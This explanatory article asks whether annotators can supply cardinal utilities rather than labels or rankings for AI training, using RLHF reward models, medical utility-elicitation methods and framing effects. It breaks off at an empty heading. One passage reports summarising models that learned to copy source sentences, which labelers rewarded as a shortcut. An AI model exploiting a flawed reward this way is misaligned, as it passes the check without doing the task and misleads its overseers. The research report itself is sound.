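# Can annotators reliably give utilities instead of labels for training AI?

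## What a utility tells a model that a label does not

AI developers pay annotators to judge examples, then train models on those judgements. Often an annotator supplies a label, which names the correct answer or category, or a ranking, which puts one answer above another. Some researchers propose asking for utilities instead. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is, and the difference between two utilities shows how much better one outcome is than the other. Medical researchers and economists have collected such numbers for decades, and have found that people's answers shift with the wording of the question, the method and the occasion. The case for using utilities in AI starts from the fact that a model that learns only which answer is correct cannot learn which mistakes are harmless and which are fatal.

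### Five ways to answer one question

Suppose a user tells a chatbot about a burning pain in their chest. The cause is either a heart attack or acid reflux, and the chatbot can tell the user either to go to hospital or to wait and see whether the pain passes. To train the chatbot on this case, a developer could ask a doctor, acting as annotator, for any of the following.

| Kind of feedback | A possible reply | What the reply leaves out |
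|---|---|---|
| Label | Reflux | How likely a heart attack is, and what missing one would cost |
| Soft label | Reflux 90%, heart attack 10% | What each mistake would cost |
| Ranking | Hospital is better advice than waiting | How much better, and whether the odds or the stakes decided it |
| Rating | Hospital 8 out of 10, waiting 3 out of 10 | Whether a step from 3 to 4 matters as much as a step from 7 to 8 |
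| Utility | Waiting at home with a heart attack 0.20, with reflux 1.00, and so on | How likely each outcome is |

A ranking is ordinal feedback, which gives only the order of the options. A utility is cardinal feedback, which also gives the distances between them. Ratings are harder to classify because they are numbers but may convey only an order. A typical scale in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) runs from "very poor" at 1 to "excellent" at 5, but those words don't establish that the step from poor to okay equals the step from good to excellent. For this reason, Whitfill and Slocum (2025) object in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that a score of 1 out of 5 does not mean one fifth as good as a score of 5.

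Researchers sometimes train on ratings as if the steps between them were equal. In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) compared six kinds of feedback, including ratings, demonstrations and corrections, on simulated walking, manipulation and driving tasks. They trained a model to match ratings from 1 to 10 by squared error. This was reasonable because a program produced the ratings by dividing a known range of rewards into ten bins of equal width, but a human annotator's ratings may not be equally spaced.

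### Utility and expected utility

It makes no sense to average ordinal utilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) shows this with two pairs of prospects, one with ordinal utilities of 2 and 4 and the other with 0 and 5. If each prospect in a pair is equally likely, the averages are 3 and 2.5, so the first pair looks better. Raising the 5 to 10 keeps all four prospects in the same order, so the new numbers describe the same preferences, but the averages become 3 and 5 and the second pair looks better.

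An adviser who does not know what is wrong with a patient has to average over the possibilities, and so needs cardinal utilities. Frank Ramsey in 1926, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, proposed measuring them with lotteries. In the encyclopedia's example, someone choosing a holiday prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. This person is offered either Bangkok for certain or a ticket that gives Cardiff with some probability and Amsterdam otherwise, and the probability is adjusted until they no longer mind which they get. If that happens when the probability of Cardiff is 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

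The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. With Amsterdam at 1 and Cardiff at 5, Bangkok is at 4, and the person's preferences are the same. Replacing every utility u with a·u + b, for any positive a and any b, only changes the scale, much like converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A single utility therefore has no meaning until two points on the scale are fixed. Even then, one person's 0.75 can't be equated with another's without further assumptions, because one may love Cardiff while the other finds it only the least bad option.

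The expected utility of an action is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that a person whose preferences among lotteries meet a few consistency conditions (for instance, never preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) chooses as though maximising expected utility.

### The chest-pain case

Say the doctor gives these utilities for the four things that can happen to the chatbot's user. The figures are illustrative.

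| | Heart attack | Reflux |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot sends the user to hospital | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Chatbot advises waiting | 0.20 | 1.00 |

Staying at home with reflux is the best outcome. A needless trip to hospital costs a little (0.05), and waiting at home through a heart attack costs a great deal. Write p for the probability of a heart attack. The expected utilities are:

Hospital: 0.90p + 0.95(1 − p) = 0.95 − 0.05p

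Waiting: 0.20p + 1.00(1 − p) = 1.00 − 0.80p

Hospital is the better advice when 0.95 − 0.05p is greater than 1.00 − 0.80p, where p is the probability of a heart attack. This happens when p exceeds 1/15, or about 6.7%. At a probability of 10%, hospital scores 0.945 and waiting scores 0.920. But a label for the most likely diagnosis would be "reflux" until the probability of a heart attack reached 50%. Between 6.7% and 50%, a chatbot that acts on the most likely diagnosis tells people to wait when they should go to hospital.

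Doctors know this calculation as the threshold model of Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* (Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues, 2018) presents it with the same four utilities. The net benefit B is the utility that a patient with the disease gains from treatment, here 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. The net harm H is the utility that a patient without the disease loses from treatment, here 1.00 − 0.95 = 0.05. The threshold is 1/(1 + B/H) = 1/(1 + 14), or 1/15 again. The formula uses only the ratio of B to H, so the arbitrary zero and unit of the utility scale don't affect the threshold. If the doctor had given the same judgements as losses of 1, 0.5, 8 and 0 points, the ratio would still be 14.

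The order of the four outcomes does not determine the threshold. If the utility of waiting through a heart attack rises from 0.20 to 0.85, the order stays the same, but B falls to 0.05 and the threshold rises to 50%. A soft label does not supply the threshold either, because it gives only the probability to compare with it.

A doctor who puts the chance of a heart attack at 10% will rank going to the hospital above waiting, and a model that learns from this ranking will give this user the right advice. But the ranking depends on both the probability of a heart attack and how good or bad each outcome is, so it may not hold for another user. If the next user is 25 years old and the probability is 3%, waiting is better (an expected utility of 0.976 against 0.9485), and the developer needs another comparison to find that out. The same four utilities work for both users, provided the outcomes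 are about as good or bad for each.

Djulbegovic and colleagues stress that the classic formula works only if the utilities do not depend on the probability. An annotator who scores "told to wait, heart attack" leniently because chest pain is usually harmless has counted that probability twice. They also note that clinicians have made little use of the model because its thresholds have typically looked implausible compared with what doctors do. Their possible reasons include that people often do not maximise expected utility, and that earlier versions of the model ignored how heavily a patient weighs the harms of treatment against its benefits. A surprising threshold may therefore mean that doctors are treating too many people or too few, or that the utilities are wrong.

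Chatbots already give this kind of advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a health tool for consumers, in January 2026. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, published the next month, tested the tool on 60 cases in 16 variants each, for a total of 960 responses. In 52% of the true emergencies, the tool recommended care that was not urgent enough. It handled classic emergencies such as stroke correctly, but it told patients with diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, to get an evaluation within 24 to 48 hours. This error rate does not show whether the tool misjudged the probabilities or gave too little weight to a missed emergency. The difference matters to a developer because more labels might improve the model's diagnoses but would not teach it how bad a missed emergency is.

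### What a reward model learns from comparisons

Chatbot developers mostly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to train models on human preferences. Lambert describes three steps. First, developers train a language model that can follow users' questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between answers and use them to train a reward model, which can score any answer. Third, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model towards answers that score well. RLHF is now one of several training stages, alongside training on worked examples and reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the result. RLHF remains the main method for tasks without such a check.

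To get from comparisons to scores, most developers use the Bradley-Terry model. If answers A and B have scores r(A) and r(B), the model takes the probability that an annotator prefers A to be

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Two options with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being chosen. A one-point lead raises the higher-scoring option's chance to 73%, and a three-point lead raises it to 95%. Training adjusts the scores to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible.

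Adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the formula's result, so the zero is arbitrary, as it is for a utility. But the unit of a Bradley-Terry score measures consistency of choice, so a larger gap between two answers means that annotators pick the better one more reliably. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, therefore advises developers to judge a reward model by how well it predicts new comparisons and by the behaviour that results, rather than treat its raw score as an absolute utility.

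How consistently people choose an answer can be a poor guide to how much the choice matters. Whitfill and Slocum imagine two comparisons. In the first, the answers differ only by an obvious spelling mistake. In the second, one answer gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong medical advice. Nearly everyone picks the better answer both times. If 99 in 100 people do, the gap between the answers' Bradley-Terry scores is about 4.6 points in both comparisons. Real datasets typically hold only one comparison for each pair of answers, so we can't even observe how often people prefer one to the other. Whitfill and Slocum also prove that no training method that uses only rankings can always find the best model.

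The chest-pain user fits the same pattern. At a 10% chance of a heart attack, the utility of going to hospital is 0.025 higher than that of waiting. At 50% it is 0.325 higher, a difference thirteen times as large. Competent doctors would probably choose hospital almost every time in both situations, so the two sets of comparisons would look alike. Yet the last step of RLHF maximises the average score over all prompts, so it accepts a lower score on one prompt for a larger gain on another, as if the scores were utilities.

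Annotators often report how strongly they prefer an answer. In early work at Anthropic, they used an eight-point scale that ran from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other. But Lambert notes that the usual practice is to reduce such ratings to "chosen" and "rejected" before training, which discards the strength of the preference.

Developers had a reason to settle on comparisons. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, an early OpenAI application of the method to language models, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) mention in a footnote that people found it hard to make fine, consistent distinctions when asked for an absolute number. In tests on synthetic tasks, comparisons were almost as useful. A footnote about early experiments is thin evidence against cardinal feedback in general, but Whitfill and Slocum report that later work also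 avoided it for fear of noise, poor calibration and mental effort.

### Reliability and validity

An annotator's answers are reliable if the annotator gives the same answer when asked the same question again, and valid if they measure what the developer meant to measure.

Some utilities need to be more reliable than others. Suppose the doctor scores a needless hospital trip at 0.95 on Monday and 0.90 on Thursday. The harm H doubles, the threshold rises from 6.7% to 12.5%, and the user with a 10% chance of a heart attack is now told to wait. If the doctor instead changes the score for waiting through a heart attack from 0.20 to 0.30, a change twice as large, the threshold rises only to 7.7%. Small differences near the top of the scale strongly affect the decision, and Ziegler's team found that people could not make such fine distinctions consistently.

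Ziegler and colleagues ran into both problems even with comparisons. When choosing the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with the hired labelers 38% of the time on the sentiment of a text and 46% on summaries of online posts. These figures measure agreement between people rather than one person's consistency, but they give some idea of the noise. The validity problem appeared when their summarising models learned to copy whole sentences from the source text, and labelers preferred the results even to summaries written by humans. The researchers suspected that some labelers checked for copying as a quick way to make sure a summary was accurate. A labeler with that habit could give the same answer every time without judging whether the summary was good. The researchers noted that testing the model on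 the same pool of labelers would not expose this fault.

A deeper doubt about the validity of utilities is that there may be nothing definite to measure. In *Artificial Intelligence and Decision-Making in Healthcare*, Bundorf and Polyakova (2022) divide a medical decision into prediction (how likely each outcome is) and preferences (how much the patient values it). They argue that many patients have no well-formed preferences about the outcomes of treatment, and that part of a clinician's work is to help patients form them. If so, a patient who puts a number on life after a stroke may be working it out on the spot, and might have given a different number if asked a different question. Lambert raises a related concern that annotators' preferences in RLHF can drift as they work through many examples, while the training treats each judgement as independent.

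### The medical precedent

Separating the probability of an outcome from its value comes from medical decision analysis, a systematic approach to difficult treatment decisions that dates from the 1950s. Yu, Healey and colleagues (2024), in *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values*, drew on it to ask what medical language models should learn. They describe a 14-year-old boy who is at the 10th percentile for height, for no known reason, and might receive growth hormone. Everyone involved could accept the same probabilities and still want different things. A doctor might weigh the rare side effects of two years of daily injections against a likely gain of little or no height. The boy might think even a chance of two extra centimetres is worth the effort, and the insurer and the drug company might disagree with both.

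A language model's default recommendation reflects its training, including RLHF on rankings by hired raters. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used a team of about 40 contractors. By changing the instructions, Yu and colleagues could have GPT-4 take the part of the treating doctor, the insurer or the boy's parents. In every case someone's values enter the model, and usually no one has measured them. This is why Yu and colleagues are interested in decision analysis, which they think shows the benefit of measuring probabilities and utilities separately, even when both remain uncertain.

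They warn that the established ways of asking for utilities often work only in well-controlled studies and miss much of what people weigh when they face a real decision. Describing the same facts differently can change the answers. The answers are also biased, and the methods are hard to scale because questioning each person directly takes a long time. Much of this experience comes from patients valuing states of their own health, whereas an annotator who scores a chatbot's advice has to value outcomes for a stranger.

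## Choosing the question to ask

Most people have never put a number on an outcome, so researchers usually ask a more familiar question and calculate the utility from the reply. They ask what risk of death a person would accept to escape an illness, how many years of life they would give up, how much they would pay, or which of two outcomes they prefer. Each calculation assumes something about how people choose, and if that assumption is wrong, even an honest and careful reply produces the wrong utility. Medical researchers use most of these methods to value health states, but some need a lot of adapting before an annotator can use them on a chatbot's answers.

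### Standard gamble

In a standard gamble, a person chooses between a certain outcome and a lottery. *A standard gamble study to determine health state utilities associated with seizures* (Robinson, Breckons and colleagues, 2025) put such choices to 302 members of the British public to find utilities for living with seizures caused by brain tumours. The first option was ten years with seizures, followed by death. The second was a gamble with some chance of ten years in perfect health and otherwise a painless death within a week. The utility is the chance of perfect health at which a person does not mind which option they get, so someone who is indifferent at a 90% chance gives life with seizures a utility of 0.90.

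The formula follows from expected utility. Set death at 0 and perfect health at 1. A gamble with a chance p of perfect health then has an expected utility of

p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 = p

so a person who is indifferent between the gamble and the seizures must give the seizures a utility of p. This is the holiday lottery again, with perfect health in place of Cardiff and death in place of Amsterdam.

People find it hard to state p directly, so researchers find it through a series of choices. *Feasibility of assessing utilities with a single-item standard gamble questionnaire* describes the two usual methods. In top-down titration, the chance of full health starts high and falls one step at a time. In the ping-pong method, it alternates between high and low values, such as 100%, 10% and 90%, that gradually converge. Robinson's team instead showed all the gambles at once, in a list of eleven rows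 from 0% to 100%. A list suits an online survey and lets the software block contradictory replies, though the researchers warn that people may favour the middle rows.

The step size limits how precisely the method can measure a utility. In the chest-pain case, the doctor gave a needless hospital trip a utility of 0.95. A search in steps of ten percentage points can only place it between 0.90 and 1.00, so the threshold for sending someone to hospital could be anywhere from zero to 12.5%. *Cognitive impairment and preferences for current health* used a finer search, with software that moved in steps of 1% and showed the risk of death by blackening faces in a grid of 100.

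The formula is correct only if people maximise expected utility and treat a 90% chance as 90%. *A Generalized Measurement Model to Quantify Health* (Krabbe, 2013) notes that the standard gamble was the gold standard for years, but that people systematically violate the theory behind it. Many have trouble with probabilities, and some dislike risk for its own sake. Someone who refuses any risk of death, however small, gives the seizures a utility of 1.00, as if they were no worse than perfect health.

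Short illnesses cause a further problem, because few people would risk death to avoid one bad day. For a single seizure, Robinson and colleagues therefore used a chained gamble, which has two steps. People first valued a severely disabled state against perfect health and death. They then chose between a day with a seizure and a gamble between a day in perfect health and a day in the disabled state. If the disabled state has a utility of A, the seizure has a utility of

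p + (1 − p) × A

The disabled state averaged 0.318. With that value, someone who is indifferent at p = 0.5 gives the seizure 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.318, or about 0.66. The chain also requires assuming that the value people gave to ten years in the disabled state applies to a single day.

After these tasks, 65% of participants said they had fully understood them and 32% said they had partly understood them. Fifty-six percent found the tasks at least a little difficult.

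### Time trade-off

The time trade-off avoids probabilities. *Introducing the composite time trade-off* (Janssen, Oppe and colleagues, 2013) gives the interviewers' script. The respondent chooses between Life A, ten years in full health, and Life B, ten years with a particular set of health problems, both followed by death. Almost everyone picks Life A at first, so the interviewer varies its length until the two lives seem equally good. If x healthy years are as good as t impaired ones, the impaired state has a utility of x/t. For example, 16 healthy years judged as good as 20 impaired ones give a utility of 16/20, or 0.80.

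*Time trade-off* (Attema, Edelaar-Peeters and colleagues, 2013) compares ways of searching for x, the offer at which a person is indifferent. Bisection halves the remaining range with each question, so everyone answers the same number of questions. Titration changes the offer by one unit at a time, so people who notice the pattern can finish early by claiming to be indifferent. Titration also gives utilities 0.10 to 0.15 higher than the ping-pong method. The smallest unit limits how precise the utilities can be. If the question covers 20 years and moves in whole years, they can only change in steps of 0.05.

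Dividing x by t assumes that people give up the same share of their time whatever the total, so a person who would give up two years out of ten should give up four out of twenty. Attema and colleagues report that utilities often change with the time frame, although studies differ on the direction. Some people care more about the next few years than about distant ones. Others could bear a condition for a year or two but would find ten years of it worse than death, so no single ratio can describe both judgements.

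### States worse than death

The lowest utility the ordinary question can give a state is 0, when Life A is shortened to nothing. But some people would rather die at once than spend ten years in extreme pain. An older follow-up question asked people to choose between immediate death and a period in the bad state combined with a period of full health. Researchers lengthened the healthy period until the person was indifferent. If nine and a half healthy years were needed to make up for half a year in the bad state, the utility was −9.5/0.5, or −19. A few such replies can dominate an average, so researchers rescaled the negative values to go no lower than −1, using rules that Janssen and colleagues call arbitrary.

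The composite time trade-off keeps the ordinary question for states better than death and replaces the follow-up. Life B now begins with ten years in full health, followed by the ten bad years. Life A is up to ten years in full health. The utility is

(x − 10)/10

where x is the length of Life A at indifference. Someone who is indifferent at six years has judged that the ten bad years cancel out four good ones, and the state gets −0.4. The lowest possible reply is zero years, so utilities stop at −1. The formula needs one more assumption, which is that the ten good years do not change how bad the later ones are.

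Janssen and colleagues tested the method on 121 people in Rotterdam. Each person valued ten health states from the EQ-5D, a standard questionnaire that describes health by the severity of problems in five areas, including mobility and pain. Nearly all participants found the instructions clear (98%) and the task easy to understand (95%). Average utilities ranged from 0.946 for slight problems with mobility to −0.104 for a state with extreme problems in four of the five areas.

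Participants may have understood the instructions but not had a definite point of indifference to report, and 60% of them said they found it difficult to decide where theirs was. The utilities could also be inaccurate even though their order is sensible. Suppose two states have true utilities of 0.90 and 0.50, but people are reluctant to give up years of life, so their answers give 0.95 and 0.71. The milder state still scores higher, but the gap between the states, which is the reason for asking for utilities, has shrunk from 0.40 to 0.24.

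Researchers were still arguing about the negative values nine years later. Earlier analyses had found that the average negative utility barely changed as states became more severe, which suggested that the replies were mostly noise. Roudijk, Donders and Stalmeier (2022), in *A threshold explanation for the lack of variation*, re-examined the replies of 983 people in the Netherlands and attributed the flat average to changes in who gave negative values. As states get worse, more people start to rate them below death, and their first negative values tend to be close to zero, which pulls the average up. Individuals did give lower utilities to more severe states. That is good evidence that the negative values carry information, but it doesn't establish that a state at −0.4 is twice as far below death as one at −0.2.

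Having an interviewer seems to matter a great deal. Janssen's participants, who were interviewed, took a median of 68 seconds per state. In an earlier online survey, the median was 17 seconds, only 60% of respondents found the instructions clear, and many answers clustered at 0, which would mean ordinary illnesses were as bad as death. That survey also used a more confusing version of the question, so the lack of an interviewer may not explain the whole difference. But annotators working alone at a screen are in a situation more like the online survey than the interview.

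British researchers have since added further checks. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2023), in *UK Valuation of EQ-5D-5L*, report that critics objected to an earlier English study because replies bunched at easy values such as 0, 0.5 and 1, and because some people gave worse states higher utilities than better ones. In the new study, each participant practised on five states before valuing ten. The software then showed them the ranking their replies implied, and they could mark any value they would reconsider. Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, report that the team completed 1,200 interviews, mostly by video, and excluded the marked values. According to *EQ-5D population norms for England*, NICE, the body that assesses treatments for the health service in England, adopted the results for use from 27 August 2026.

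### Rating scale

A rating scale is much simpler because the person places the outcome directly on the scale, without searching for a point of indifference. In *Transhiatal vs extended transthoracic resection in oesophageal carcinoma*, patients marked a cross on a 100-millimetre line running from "worst imaginable health" to "perfect health". Dividing the position in millimetres by 100 gives a number from 0 to 1, so a cross at 70 millimetres gives 0.70.

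Researchers need to choose the ends of the line carefully. The "feeling thermometer" in *Valuation of scleroderma and psoriatic arthritis health states by the general public* had death at 0 instead of the worst imaginable health. Scores from the two kinds of scale are not comparable until the researcher knows where a person would put death on the scale that starts at the worst imaginable health. If someone puts death at 20 and an illness at 60 on that scale, the illness has a utility of (60 − 20)/(100 − 20), or 0.50, on a scale where death is 0.

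The formula assumes that equal distances on the line represent equal differences in utility, but nothing in the task ensures this, because the person gives nothing up. Someone who moves from 0.80 to 0.90 in a standard gamble is refusing a risk they would otherwise have taken, while on the line they only move a pen by a centimetre. Many researchers therefore do not count these scores as true utilities, even though people find the scale easier than the gamble or the time trade-off.

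### Willingness to pay

Economists often measure the value of an improvement by the most a person would pay for it. Whitfill and Slocum adapted this to chatbots. Their labelers put the better of two answers on top, then entered the most they would be happy to spend to get it instead of the worse one. At any higher price, they would rather keep the money and accept the worse answer. The amount w is the difference between the utilities of the two answers:

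u(better) − u(worse) = w

A labeler types the amount directly instead of working through a series of offers. The amount measures the gap between two answers, not a position on a scale from 0 to 1, but gaps are enough for the chest-pain decision. If a doctor would pay $5 to spare a user a needless hospital trip and $70 to spare them a heart attack at home, the ratio is 14 and the threshold is 1/15, as before.

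The formula assumes that each extra dollar matters equally to the person paying, which is reasonable for small sums. But a doctor who would pay $500 to avoid the needless trip would have to offer $7,000 to avoid the heart attack at home, and may not have that much money. A limited budget therefore shrinks the largest gaps, the ones developers most need to know about.

Whitfill and Slocum asked labelers to state payments but did not collect them. They would have preferred real payments but found them impractical, and they cite research in which stated and real payments were fairly close. They also tried a version without dollars, in which one reference improvement counts as 1 and the labeler values every other improvement relative to it. This removes the budget, but the labeler has to judge ratios directly and keep the reference in mind throughout.

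### Utilities from choices

In a discrete choice experiment, people only say which of two or more options they prefer. *Utility Engineering* (2025) contains a typical question, although its respondents were language models. The question gives two descriptions of the world, asks which the respondent would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as a reply. The researchers varied the order of the options and recorded how often the models chose each one.

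No one has to find a point of indifference, because indifference shows up as an even split. For other splits, the Bradley-Terry formula can run backwards. If a share P of choices favour A over B, then

u(A) − u(B) = ln(P/(1 − P))

A 75% share gives a gap of 1.1, and a 90% share gives 2.2. Krabbe traces the idea to the psychologist Louis Thurstone, who proposed in the 1920s that people perceive each option's value with some random error. The economist Daniel McFadden later let an option's value depend on its features, such as the cost and length of a proposed road. Researchers can then estimate the value of a combination of features that nobody has judged.

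In best-worst scaling, a person sees several options and picks the best and the worst. With four answers, those two picks settle five of the six possible pairs, whereas picking only the best settles three. A simple way to score an answer is to take the number of times people chose it as best, subtract the number of times they chose it as worst, and divide the result by the number of times it appeared. More elaborate scoring methods fit a formula like the one above. When a choice has more than two options, these formulas also assume that adding another option does not change the relative popularity of any two existing options.

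The main assumption is that people choose more consistently when more is at stake. This can fail, as Whitfill and Slocum's comparison of a spelling mistake with dangerous medical advice shows. Choices also give no fixed zero or unit, so the earlier English study combined them with time trade-offs in a single model to place them on the health scale. Critics found the combination hard to interpret, and the new UK study used time trade-offs alone.

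### Anchors for a chatbot's answers

A standard gamble needs a best and a worst outcome, known as anchors. In medicine these are usually full health and death, which rarely suit a conversation with a chatbot. In one of Whitfill and Slocum's examples, two accurate answers explain the term "nuclear family", and the better one is more formal and informative. Hardly anyone would accept a noticeable risk of death to get the better one. If an annotator would accept a risk of one in a million, the worse answer would have a utility of 0.999999, as would most other imperfect chatbot answers.

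Years of life have no counterpart either, since a slightly clumsy definition does not last for ten years. A developer could ask how many minutes a user should be willing to wait for the better answer, but that would be a willingness-to-pay question with time in place of money. The minutes would measure what the user gives up, not how long the outcome lasts, so dividing x by t would make no sense. For chest pain, however, death and years of life are both real stakes, so the medical questions can stay almost as they are.

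The simplest replacement is the best and worst answers to the same prompt. Similarly, patients in *What Rankings, Ratings, and Utilities Do Breast Cancer Patients Place* chose, for instance, between a guaranteed good breast reconstruction and a gamble with a 95% chance of an excellent one and a 5% chance of a poor one.

Hui and Boutilier (2012), in *Toward Experiential Utility Elicitation for Interface Customization*, applied the method to software that suggested text formatting in PowerPoint. In the best outcome, a user needed little help and saw one perfect suggestion; in the worst, a user needed a lot of help and saw ten useless ones. Participants only had to say whether they preferred a system that always behaved in one way or a mixed system that gave the best outcome some of the time and the worst the rest of the time. If a participant prefers the mixed system when it gives the best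 outcome 50% of the time, the consistent system's outcome has a utility below 0.50, and the next question can try 25%. Four questions are enough to find a utility to within 0.1, and seven to within 0.01.

For a chatbot, the annotator could choose between giving every user answer B and giving 80 users in 100 the best answer and the other 20 the worst. An annotator who is indifferent between the two would be giving B a utility of 0.80. Describing the odds as numbers of users suits a model that will answer the same question many times. But an annotator may also reject the mixture because they dislike treating users unequally.

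Anchors that change with each prompt have a serious drawback. An answer halfway between the best and worst explanations of "nuclear family" gets 0.50, and so does an answer halfway between good and dangerous medical advice. *Local Utility Elicitation in GAI Models* (2012) uses local anchors of this kind to value one group of an outcome's features at a time. To compare across prompts, someone must also place each pair of anchors on a common scale. An answer with a local utility v then has an overall utility of

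u(worst) + v × (u(best) − u(worst))

Suppose the explanations run from 0.98 to 1.00 on the common scale and the medical answers run from 0.20 to 1.00. An answer rated halfway between the worst and best for its prompt then gets 0.99 if it is an explanation and 0.60 if it is a medical answer. Without this conversion to the common scale, a model can't learn from the ratings that the medical prompt matters more, and conveying such differences was the main argument for collecting utilities.

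Alternatively, a developer can choose one pair of anchors for all prompts, such as a user who dies because of the advice at 0 and a user who gets everything they needed at 1. Everyday answers would then all have utilities close to 1, but a chained gamble can separate them. Suppose an annotator gives a wasted working day a utility of 0.99. They can then compare a mediocre answer with a gamble between a perfect answer and a wasted day. If they are indifferent when the chance of each is 50%, the mediocre answer has a utility of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.99, or 0.995. However, an error in the wasted day's utility affects every answer measured against it. If the wasted day should have been at 0.98, the mediocre answer's shortfall from 1 doubles from 0.005 to 0.01, and the shortfalls of the other answers double too. Attema and colleagues advise against chaining in the time trade-off where full health can serve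 as the anchor, because chaining takes extra work and is likely to introduce biases.

Anchors should describe both what the chatbot wrote and what happens to the user. If an anchor gives only the reply "wait and see", annotators have to guess whether the user has reflux or a heart attack, and their guess affects the utility they assign.

### Time and cost

Time trade-offs are expensive. Each state takes about a minute, and someone has to explain and supervise the task. The UK researchers offered each participant £50 for an interview that produced ten values. At £5 a value, 25,000 values would cost £125,000, excluding interviewers' pay.

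One group of Hui and Boutilier's participants took about 30 minutes to value 18 outcomes by thinking about the gambles. A second group did 20 formatting tasks for every question, to experience both options before choosing. This took two hours, and their utilities differed significantly from the first group's. Hui and Boutilier believe the second group's utilities are more accurate, although their experiment could not prove it. Annotators of chatbot answers are mostly in the first group's position, since they can read the advice but have to imagine following it.

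Asking annotators for their willingness to pay as well as a ranking takes only a little more time. Whitfill and Slocum's labelers reported that it made each example take roughly 6% to 10% longer. A single choice between two answers is faster still, but it takes many choices to estimate the utility gap precisely. If 90 out of 100 annotators prefer answer A, the true share could easily be from 84% to 96%, which corresponds to a gap of 1.7 to 3.2 in log-odds.

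| Method | Question about a chatbot's answer | Result | Main assumption | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard gamble | What chance p of the best outcome, with the worst otherwise, is as good as this one for certain? | Utility = p | People maximise expected utility and take probabilities at face value | About 30 minutes for 18 outcomes |
| Time trade-off | How many healthy years x are as good as t years in the state the advice leads to? | Utility = x/t | People give up the same share of any length of time | About a minute per state, plus practice and an interviewer |
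| Composite time trade-off, for states worse than death | How many healthy years x are as good as ten healthy years followed by ten bad ones? | Utility = (x − 10)/10 | As above, and earlier good years do not change the value of later bad ones | As above |
| Rating scale | Where does this outcome belong between the worst and the best? | Utility = score/100 | Equal distances mean equal differences in utility | One mark per outcome |
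| Willingness to pay | What is the most you would pay to get the better answer? | Gap = amount | Each dollar matters equally | 6% to 10% longer than ranking |
| Choices | Which answer is better? | Gap = ln(P/(1 − P)) | People choose more consistently when the gap is larger | One click per choice, but many choices per pair |

A developer can combine these methods, using slow gambles for the few outcomes that serve as anchors and quick ratings or prices for the thousands of answers in between. The anchors are worth the extra time because an error in one changes every utility that depends on it.

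## Wording and presenting the question

People often answer a question differently when the same facts are worded differently, which psychologists call a framing effect. Their answers also change with irrelevant numbers on the page, the other items shown, and whether they will really have to pay. These shifts can distort utilities more than rankings, because a shift too small to reverse the order of two items can still double the difference between their utilities.

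### Survival and mortality

McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, asked 238 patients with chronic illnesses, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians to imagine having lung cancer and to choose between surgery and radiation therapy. Some read how many patients in 100 would live, and others how many would die.

| | Survival wording | Mortality wording |
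|---|---|---|
| Surgery | 90 live through treatment, 68 are alive after one year, 34 after five | 10 die during or just after surgery, 32 by the end of one year, 66 by the end of five |
| Radiation | All live through treatment, 77 are alive after one year, 22 after five | None die during treatment, 23 by the end of one year, 78 by the end of five |

Tversky and Kahneman (1986), in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, describe a choice between radiation and surgery, which carries an immediate risk of death but gives a better chance of living five years. 18% of people preferred radiation when they read the survival figures and 44% when they read the mortality figures. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that cutting the immediate risk of death from 10% to 0% looks like a bigger improvement than raising survival from 90% to 100%. In their theory, people judge outcomes as changes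 from a reference point, and each further step away from that point counts for less. The difference between 0 and 10 deaths out of 100 therefore seems larger than the difference between 90 and 100 survivors, which is further from the reference point.

McNeil's team asked for a choice, but a standard gamble also describes a risk in words, so its wording could affect the answers too. Suppose the doctor in the chest-pain case is valuing a needless trip to hospital. When the screen gives the chance of the best outcome, the doctor is indifferent at 95%, for a utility of 0.95. When it gives the risk of the worst outcome, the doctor will accept no more than 3%, for a utility of 0.97. The second wording lowers the harm H from 0.05 to 0.03 and the threshold for sending someone to hospital from 6.7% to 4.1%. A user with a 5% chance of a heart attack would be sent to hospital under the second wording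 but not the first.

Some of the lung cancer result may come from confusing arithmetic. The mortality figures are running totals, so the 32 deaths in the first year include the 10 from surgery. Macchi and Zulato (2021), in *Numbers do not add up!*, suspected that people were adding the figures together and getting 108 deaths among 100 patients. They repeated the original question with 150 students in Milan and found an even larger effect. Surgery was chosen by 81% of those who read the survival figures and 20% of those who read the mortality figures, and several participants complained that the deaths came to more than 100. In a second experiment, some students instead read how many more patients would die in each period (10, then 22, then 34). In this experiment, 73% chose surgery with the survival wording and 71% with the mortality wording.

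This is good evidence that misreading inflated the effect, but weaker evidence that misreading was the only cause, because only 45 people read each of the clearer versions and a true gap of up to about 20 percentage points could have gone unnoticed. Macchi and Zulato put the overall gap in the 1982 study at 17 points, with 75% choosing surgery under one wording and 58% under the other. (Tversky and Kahneman's larger gap may cover only some versions of the question, since McNeil's team also varied whether it named the treatments and gave life expectancy.) Macchi and Zulato also cite two earlier studies that listed deaths period by period, only one of which found a framing effect.

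The systematic review *Describing treatment effects to patients* found that people were about one and a half times as likely to prefer surgery when they read about survival. The effect was less convincing in the better studies and in studies of actual decisions.

### Stray numbers

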